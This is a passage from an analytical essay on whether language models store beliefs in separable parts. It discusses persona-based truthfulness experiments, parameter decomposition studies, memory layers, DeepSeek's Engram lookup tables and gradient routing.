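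The best experiment found on stored claims is in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained small transformers on equations from several invented speakers, each equation labelled with its speaker's name. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, the true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, and the false meaning subtraction, so that they give 1. Truthful speakers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful speakers used it at most 20% of the time.

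The researchers then showed the model new speakers using only some of the operators, and tested what it predicted they would answer with the others. When the original speakers were split into a truthful group and an untruthful group, the model gave the true answer a higher probability for new speakers who had been more truthful with the operators it had seen them use. When each original speaker was truthful about different operators, the model's answers varied widely. The speaker's name was thus a cue for a body of claims, including some that the model had never seen that speaker make.

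Larger models show similar effects. When Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, human judges rated 58% of its answers to unrelated questions truthful, up from 32%. Training on false answers lowered the share to 7%. Some of the improvement may come from a habit of answering "no", which is often correct on this test. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on archaic names for birds led a model to adopt the character of someone living in the 1800s. The narrow training affected far more than bird names, but playing a character may be closer to what Stalnaker calls acceptance than to belief.

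Cues can also affect what a model learns. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions tagged with random strings, one for reliable definitions and another for unreliable ones. The model then absorbed new definitions more strongly when they had the reliable tag, as if the tags meant "true" and "false".

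None of these experiments tests whether a model combines claims from two conflicting sources or keeps each source's claims together. Joshi and colleagues' equations could be adapted to test this. Truthful speakers would use # for addition and @ for multiplication, while untruthful speakers would use # for subtraction and @ for addition. After training on equations with one operator each, the model would complete "(3 # 2) @ 4". The answer is 20 with the truthful speakers' meanings, 5 with the untruthful speakers' meanings, and 9 or 4 with one meaning from each.

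| Meaning of # | Meaning of @ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 20 |
| False | False | 5 |
| True | False | 9 |
| False | True | 4 |

A model with a fragment for each group should answer 20 after a truthful speaker's name and 5 after an untruthful one's. Answers of 9 or 4 would mean it was mixing the groups' claims. The training would need to include two-step equations with other operators, since a model not trained on them might fail for the same reason as Balesni and colleagues' models.

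A model could still get 20 and 5 by storing each speaker's use of each operator as a separate item. To rule this out, researchers could introduce a new speaker who uses only #, always with its true meaning, and ask for that speaker's answer to the same problem. To reach 20, the model would have to infer from the speaker's use of # that @ also has its true meaning, because the two true meanings belong together, and then apply both.

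## Weights that divide into separately acting parts

A network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over many neurons and layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, suggest that this scattered storage could still be a single component of the weights. The network would need the component whenever it used the fact, but at any other time we could set it to zero without changing the output.

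Such a component would always be part of the weights, as a standing belief must be, but would contribute to some answers and not to others. Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought dispositions could not do both. The component would also be an example of the covert encoding they conceded might exist.

### Writing the weights as a sum

We have already divided the eight weights of Clouseau's linear memory in this way, as the sum of a table for the train and a table for the hotel. If we multiply the hotel table by any number from 0 to 1 and ask about the train, the answer is still (2, 1).

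The weights alone give no reason to prefer this division to the one with the keys (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2. But if Clouseau asks about the train and the hotel, this division is more efficient because he needs only one table for each question. With the other division, he needs both tables each time. For the train, they contribute (1.5, 2) and (0.5, −1), which add up to the right answer.

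Parameter decomposition is a method for dividing the weights into components when nobody knows the keys. Braun and colleagues require that the components add up to the network's weights, that each is as simple as possible, and that only a few are needed for any input. Their first method estimated how much each component influenced the output for a given input, kept a fixed number of the most influential ones, and trained these to reproduce the output. This took a lot of computation because every component was as large as the whole network, and the results depended on choosing in advance the right number to keep.

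Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use smaller pieces of the same form as Clouseau's tables. Each piece reads one pattern, v_c, and writes another, u_c. For an input x, they replace a table of weights with

W(x) = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ,

where each m_c is a random number between g_c(x) and 1. The number g_c(x) is the component's causal importance. If it is 1, the network needs the whole component for this input, and if it is 0, we can remove as much of the component as we like. For a question about the train, the train table should have an importance of 1 and the hotel table an importance of 0.

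Training adjusts the components, along with small networks that predict their importance, to minimize

L = L_weights + β_1 L_output + β_2 L_importance.

The first term measures how far the components are from adding up to the original weights. The second measures how much the output changes when the components are randomly reduced. The third adds up the importances, since otherwise the method could succeed trivially by calling every component important. (The full objective also repeats the second term one layer at a time.)

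### Toy networks with known answers

Both groups tested their methods on the small network that represents five features as the corners of a pentagon in two dimensions. Its table has ten weights, two for each feature, so the right answer is five components with two weights each. Braun and colleagues' components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. The random method gave a cosine of 1.000 and lengths within 1% of the correct values.

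This is a weak test of whether the methods can separate superposed beliefs, because the features share activations but each of the ten weights belongs to a single feature. Anyone who knew the design could read off the components.

A second toy network is more like Clouseau's memory. It has 50 hidden units and learns to compute 100 simple functions, one for each input feature. Each feature enters as a random pattern over 1,000 numbers, so nearly every weight leading to the hidden units affects all 100 functions. Despite this superposition, Bushnaq and colleagues divided these weights into 100 components, each of which computed the function for a different feature.

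The weights leading out of the hidden units gave a different result. The earlier method had also divided them into about 100 components, roughly one for each feature. The random method found 50 pieces, but a single feature made many of them important at once, so they seemed to form one block. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier division was a mistake caused by a poor choice of how many components to keep. A decomposition can therefore produce separate parts that the network does not have, so finding components is not enough to show that a network's beliefs are separable.

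### A whole language model

The largest language model that anyone seems to have decomposed as a whole has only four layers and 67 million weights, about a twentieth as many as GPT-2 XL. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided all 24 tables of weights in its attention and MLP blocks into components. Random reductions test only a few of the possible combinations of supposedly unimportant components, so they also used an optimizer to search for the combination whose reduction would do the most damage.

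The researchers allowed for 38,912 components, but training used only about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of these at each token, or about 2%. When they repeated the procedure with half to four times as many components available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The activation-based methods they compared it with used more features whenever more were available. This is some evidence that the number of components depends on the model and not just on the researchers' settings.

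For the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Two groups of components contribute most to this prediction. One carries information about gender forward from "princess", and the other responds to the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. When the researchers removed one component of the first group from the original model, its top prediction changed to "his".

Six components are enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895 when every other removable component is removed. The other components can still change this result, because when an optimizer chose how much of each one to put back, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 components still worked fairly well under this test, although the probability fell to 0.443.

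So a few components can be enough to produce an answer even when the others also have an effect. Many of the 150 probably keep the network from giving a different answer.

The decomposition of the whole model has a similar weakness. After 20 steps, a search for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant components had found one that changed the model's predictions moderately, by 0.83 on a scale where 0 means no change. After 320 steps, the change was 40, so some of these components matter a great deal together. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition has to withstand every such search, because an optimizer can exploit tiny amounts of noise from unused components, but they want theirs to be more robust than it is.

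The components also don't fully account for the model. When the researchers kept only the components counted as important for each token, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its original training.

### Needed components and active components

Part of a network can contribute to a conclusion and still have a causal importance of 0, so causal importance doesn't quite measure what the selective-activity test is about. Suppose Clouseau thinks of the train and the hotel together. The two facts contribute 3 and 4 to the total, and any total above 2 leads him to conclude that the butler is lying. If we decompose his memory by looking only at this conclusion, we can give the train table an importance of 1 and the hotel table an importance of 0, because the total stays between 3 and 7 however much of the hotel table we remove. The result would suggest that he reasoned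 from the train alone, although both facts contributed.

This is a version of the problem that Stich raised for Clark. It is less serious in language models, where the method compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If a second belief makes the answer more probable, removing it will usually change those probabilities noticeably, but it may not when the first belief has already made the answer nearly certain.

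Bushnaq and colleagues also measure how strongly the current input matches the pattern a component responds to. This measure would count both of Clouseau's beliefs as active. It can also count a component as active when later parts of the model suppress its effects, so neither measure is enough alone. Someone who wants to know which belief a model used should look for components that both respond to the input and affect the answer.

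According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which introduces the 2026 method, the method would also have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all used at every token of every prompt. This may not matter much for belief, because there would be little common-sense reason to treat two pieces of information as separate beliefs if they never acted apart under any circumstances. But a method is limited to the inputs it is given, so two beliefs that happened to come up together in every training text would look like one.

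### Skills, words and facts

Most of the components that Bushnaq and colleagues describe correspond to skills or kinds of word. One responds to "it", others to opening brackets, and another to words about position in time, such as "December". Two components that are active at nearly every token together make the model attend to recent tokens. The component that carries gender forward from "princess" responds to many female names, other words about women, and some unrelated scientific text. It may help the model act as if it believed that princesses are female, but it is not specific to that belief.

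These results fit Boleda's (2025) argument in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* that language models encode much of their knowledge of word forms and sentence structure in a nearly discrete way and use distributed codes elsewhere. If she is right, grammar may divide into parts more easily than knowledge of the world does.

Bushnaq and colleagues also changed how the model completes emoticons by editing a single component. The component responds to the start of an emoticon, such as a colon, and they replaced its output with the pattern for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional retraining with 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case. Still, the edit shows that changing a component found by decomposition can alter one habit of the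 model.

Facts are harder to find because each is used so rarely. In the main decomposition, a component counted as in use only if its average importance was above one in a million, so a component for a fact that came up less than once in a million tokens would not count. A model with 67 million weights also has little room for rare facts.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, looked for facts more directly, using GPT-2 small and only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active components. In the first MLP block, two were active only for parts of Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". Suppressing either athlete's components in the original model made the right sport much less probable for that athlete and had little effect on the prediction for the other. For Bryant, the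 effect was largest when they suppressed a component at both his first name and his last name.

This is the closest parameter decomposition has come to a component for a single fact. But we can't tell from two sentences whether the component at "Woods" stores only his sport. The component comes into use before the model reaches the words for the relation, as the key in a ROME edit does, so it could belong to a whole file on Woods. Christensen and Smith tested the suppression on 100 other synthetic facts, which helps rule out general damage. To rule out a file on Woods, one would have to ask the altered model where he was born and whether he is an athlete.

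The component also worked in only one direction. After the suppression, the model still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. As with the reversal curse, the stored item seems to be only part of the belief.

### Larger models, with weaker requirements

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed weights in Qwen-3-8B, which has about 120 times as many weights as the four-layer model. In their main tests, however, they decomposed only one table of weights in each of three models. They tied each component to a feature in the model's activations and trained the components to reproduce the output of that table rather than of the whole model.

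To test whether the components made sense, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four examples that activated a component and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For Gemma-2-2B, the language model was right 62% of the time with their components and 20% with components from the 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues. That method had worked on a very small model, but it did no better than chance on a table of weights from a model with about two billion, at least as Cao and colleagues applied it.

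Cao and colleagues' success depended on dropping the requirements that components add up to the original weights and that unimportant ones be removable in any combination. They had tested both requirements and found mixed or negative effects. But these requirements are what would make a component a separately acting part of the model's own memory. Without them, the components may describe what the table does on ordinary text but not be separate parts of it.

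Another approach is to look for broader divisions. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes a way to divide MLP weights into directions involved in reciting text word for word and directions involved in generalizing. The method sorts directions by how sharply the model's errors change as the weights move along them. This would separate two kinds of ability, but either part could still contain thousands of superposed facts.

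A better test for belief would use a trained network for which the right answer is known, as in the toy models, but one that stores facts. Researchers could teach a small transformer several hundred invented facts that no rule connects, decompose it, and remove one component at a time. If each removal erased one fact and nothing else, the network would pass the single-change test through parts that ordinary training had produced. The network would then not count as widely distributed under the 1990 paper's definition, however much the facts shared its weights.

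### Memory layers

Engineers can also build separate storage into a network. A memory layer has a large table of slots and works much like a modern Hopfield network, but it blends the values of only the few slots that best match its input, and the slots' contents are learned during training. Berges and colleagues developed large versions of this design for language models in 2024.

A fact may use several slots, each of which may also serve other facts. But this sharing is limited because the network reads only a few slots for any given input.

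This suits a model that has to learn new facts one at a time. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes a method that updates only the slots most specific to the new material:

1. Run the model on the new text and record which slots it reads.
2. Rank these slots by a score that is high if the new text reads a slot often and other text seldom reads it.
3. Train only the highest-ranked slots, and keep the rest of the model fixed.

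The score is a version of TF-IDF, which search engines use to find words that are characteristic of a document. The basic form multiplies a word's frequency in one document by the logarithm of its rarity across all documents. Suppose one slot accounts for 10% of the model's reads on the new text, but the model also reads it on all 1,000 samples of other text. Its score is 0.10 × log(1,000/1,000), which is 0. Another slot accounts for 4% of the reads on the new text, but the model reads it on only 10 of the 1,000 samples. Its score is 0.04 × log(1,000/10), or about 0.18, so the second slot gets the update. ROME's formula similarly writes a correction where common keys will not retrieve it.

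On factual questions, this method gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than retraining the whole model or using LoRA, a common method that trains a small added set of weights. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar result for memory layers added to already trained models. In tests with trivia and other factual questions, the models adapted quickly and forgot little. Retraining the whole model taught it less and made it much worse at tasks such as school mathematics problems.

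A network that learns this way is a better model of Henry than one that must change many of its weights for every fact. But tests of general performance do not show whether the network retains the facts most closely related to the new one. A slot that is rarely used for other text may still store something about the same person or place. Researchers would need to test the network on related questions, such as questions about the Louvre after an edit to the Eiffel Tower.

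How far the 1990 argument applies to a memory layer depends on what the layer's slots hold. If each fact has its own slot, or a few slots that it barely shares, we can isolate that fact, and the network does not store it in a widely distributed way. But the model's other layers still have ordinary weights, which could also store facts, and the argument could still apply to those.

### Looking up phrases in Engram

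Researchers at DeepSeek described another kind of store, called Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). Engram looks up entries by the words of the text instead of comparing the model's activations with stored keys. When the model reaches "Tower" in "the Eiffel Tower", it looks up entries for "Eiffel Tower" and "the Eiffel Tower". One model in the paper has 26.7 billion weights, with 5.7 billion of them in the lookup tables.

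A released model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has since adopted Engram, giving it 196 billion weights split evenly between two layers. Each layer looks up phrases of two, three and four tokens, using eight tables for each length, with about 16 million entries per table. Together, the 48 tables hold about 768 million entries of 256 numbers each.

There are far more possible phrases than entries, so a fixed formula assigns phrases to entries and some phrases have to share. Using eight tables keeps this sharing from doing much harm. If the text contains 160 million different phrases of a given length, each entry serves about ten of them. Changing all eight entries for "Eiffel Tower" also affects about 72 other phrases, but almost certainly in only one of their eight entries each. The phrases are superposed because they share entries, but we can still change one drastically while changing each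 of the others only slightly.

A retrieved entry does not always affect the model. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that Engram uses the model's current activations to compute a gate, a number that scales the entry. If the entry does not fit the context, the gate suppresses it. In a text about the computer scientist Michael Jordan, for example, the gate could suppress an entry that mostly reflects the basketball player.

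This is close to selective activity. The entry persists whether or not the model is using it, becomes active here because the name appears, and can still have almost no effect. We can also observe the gate directly, without asking what the model would have answered if the entry had been missing.

But the gate selects among phrases in context, not among beliefs. It scales everything retrieved at that point together, so it cannot pass on Jordan's sport without his birthplace. The entries are also tied to words, so a description such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" would not retrieve the entry for "Prince", although other parts of the model might make the connection. Gates also tend to open for names and fixed phrases, where an entry might help complete a familiar expression without storing any fact about the thing named.

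The 1990 argument therefore doesn't apply to Engram's phrases, because we can isolate their entries. But the same question arises on a smaller scale for the propositions about Prince within one entry. The rest of the model is an ordinary network, as with memory layers.

### Training knowledge into chosen parts

Memory layers and Engram separate information by how the model retrieves it, whereas *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that separates it by its source in the training data. The method blocks some of the adjustments that backpropagation would normally make, so that chosen documents or words can change only a chosen region of the network.

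Suppose a linear network has two weights that both start at 0, a question sets its inputs to (1, 1), and the right answer is 2. Ordinary training changes both weights equally and ends with (1, 1). If we instead route all the learning to the first weight by blocking changes to the second, training ends with (2, 0). Both networks answer correctly, but if we then set the first weight to 0, the ordinary network outputs 1 and the routed network outputs 0.

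With a larger network, we could route what Lewis learns on foot to one region and what he learns on the train to another, then retrain either region without changing the weights in the other. He would have two separately stored bodies of information, but not yet two fragments, because routing controls where the network learns something but not when it uses it. In the example with two weights, answering any later question that depends on the first input will also use the first weight. To keep the two regions from contributing to the same answer, Lewis would still need something that switches between them according to whether he is walking or taking the train.

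The 1990 argument also still applies within each region under gradient routing. The beliefs Lewis acquired on foot may share all the weights of their region, in which case the method does not separate his belief about Nassau Street from his belief about the railway. The method also does not guarantee that a belief is stored in only one region. If an unlabelled document also gives the direction of Nassau Street, ordinary training can store a second copy of the belief elsewhere, and that copy would remain after we deleted everything he had learned on foot.
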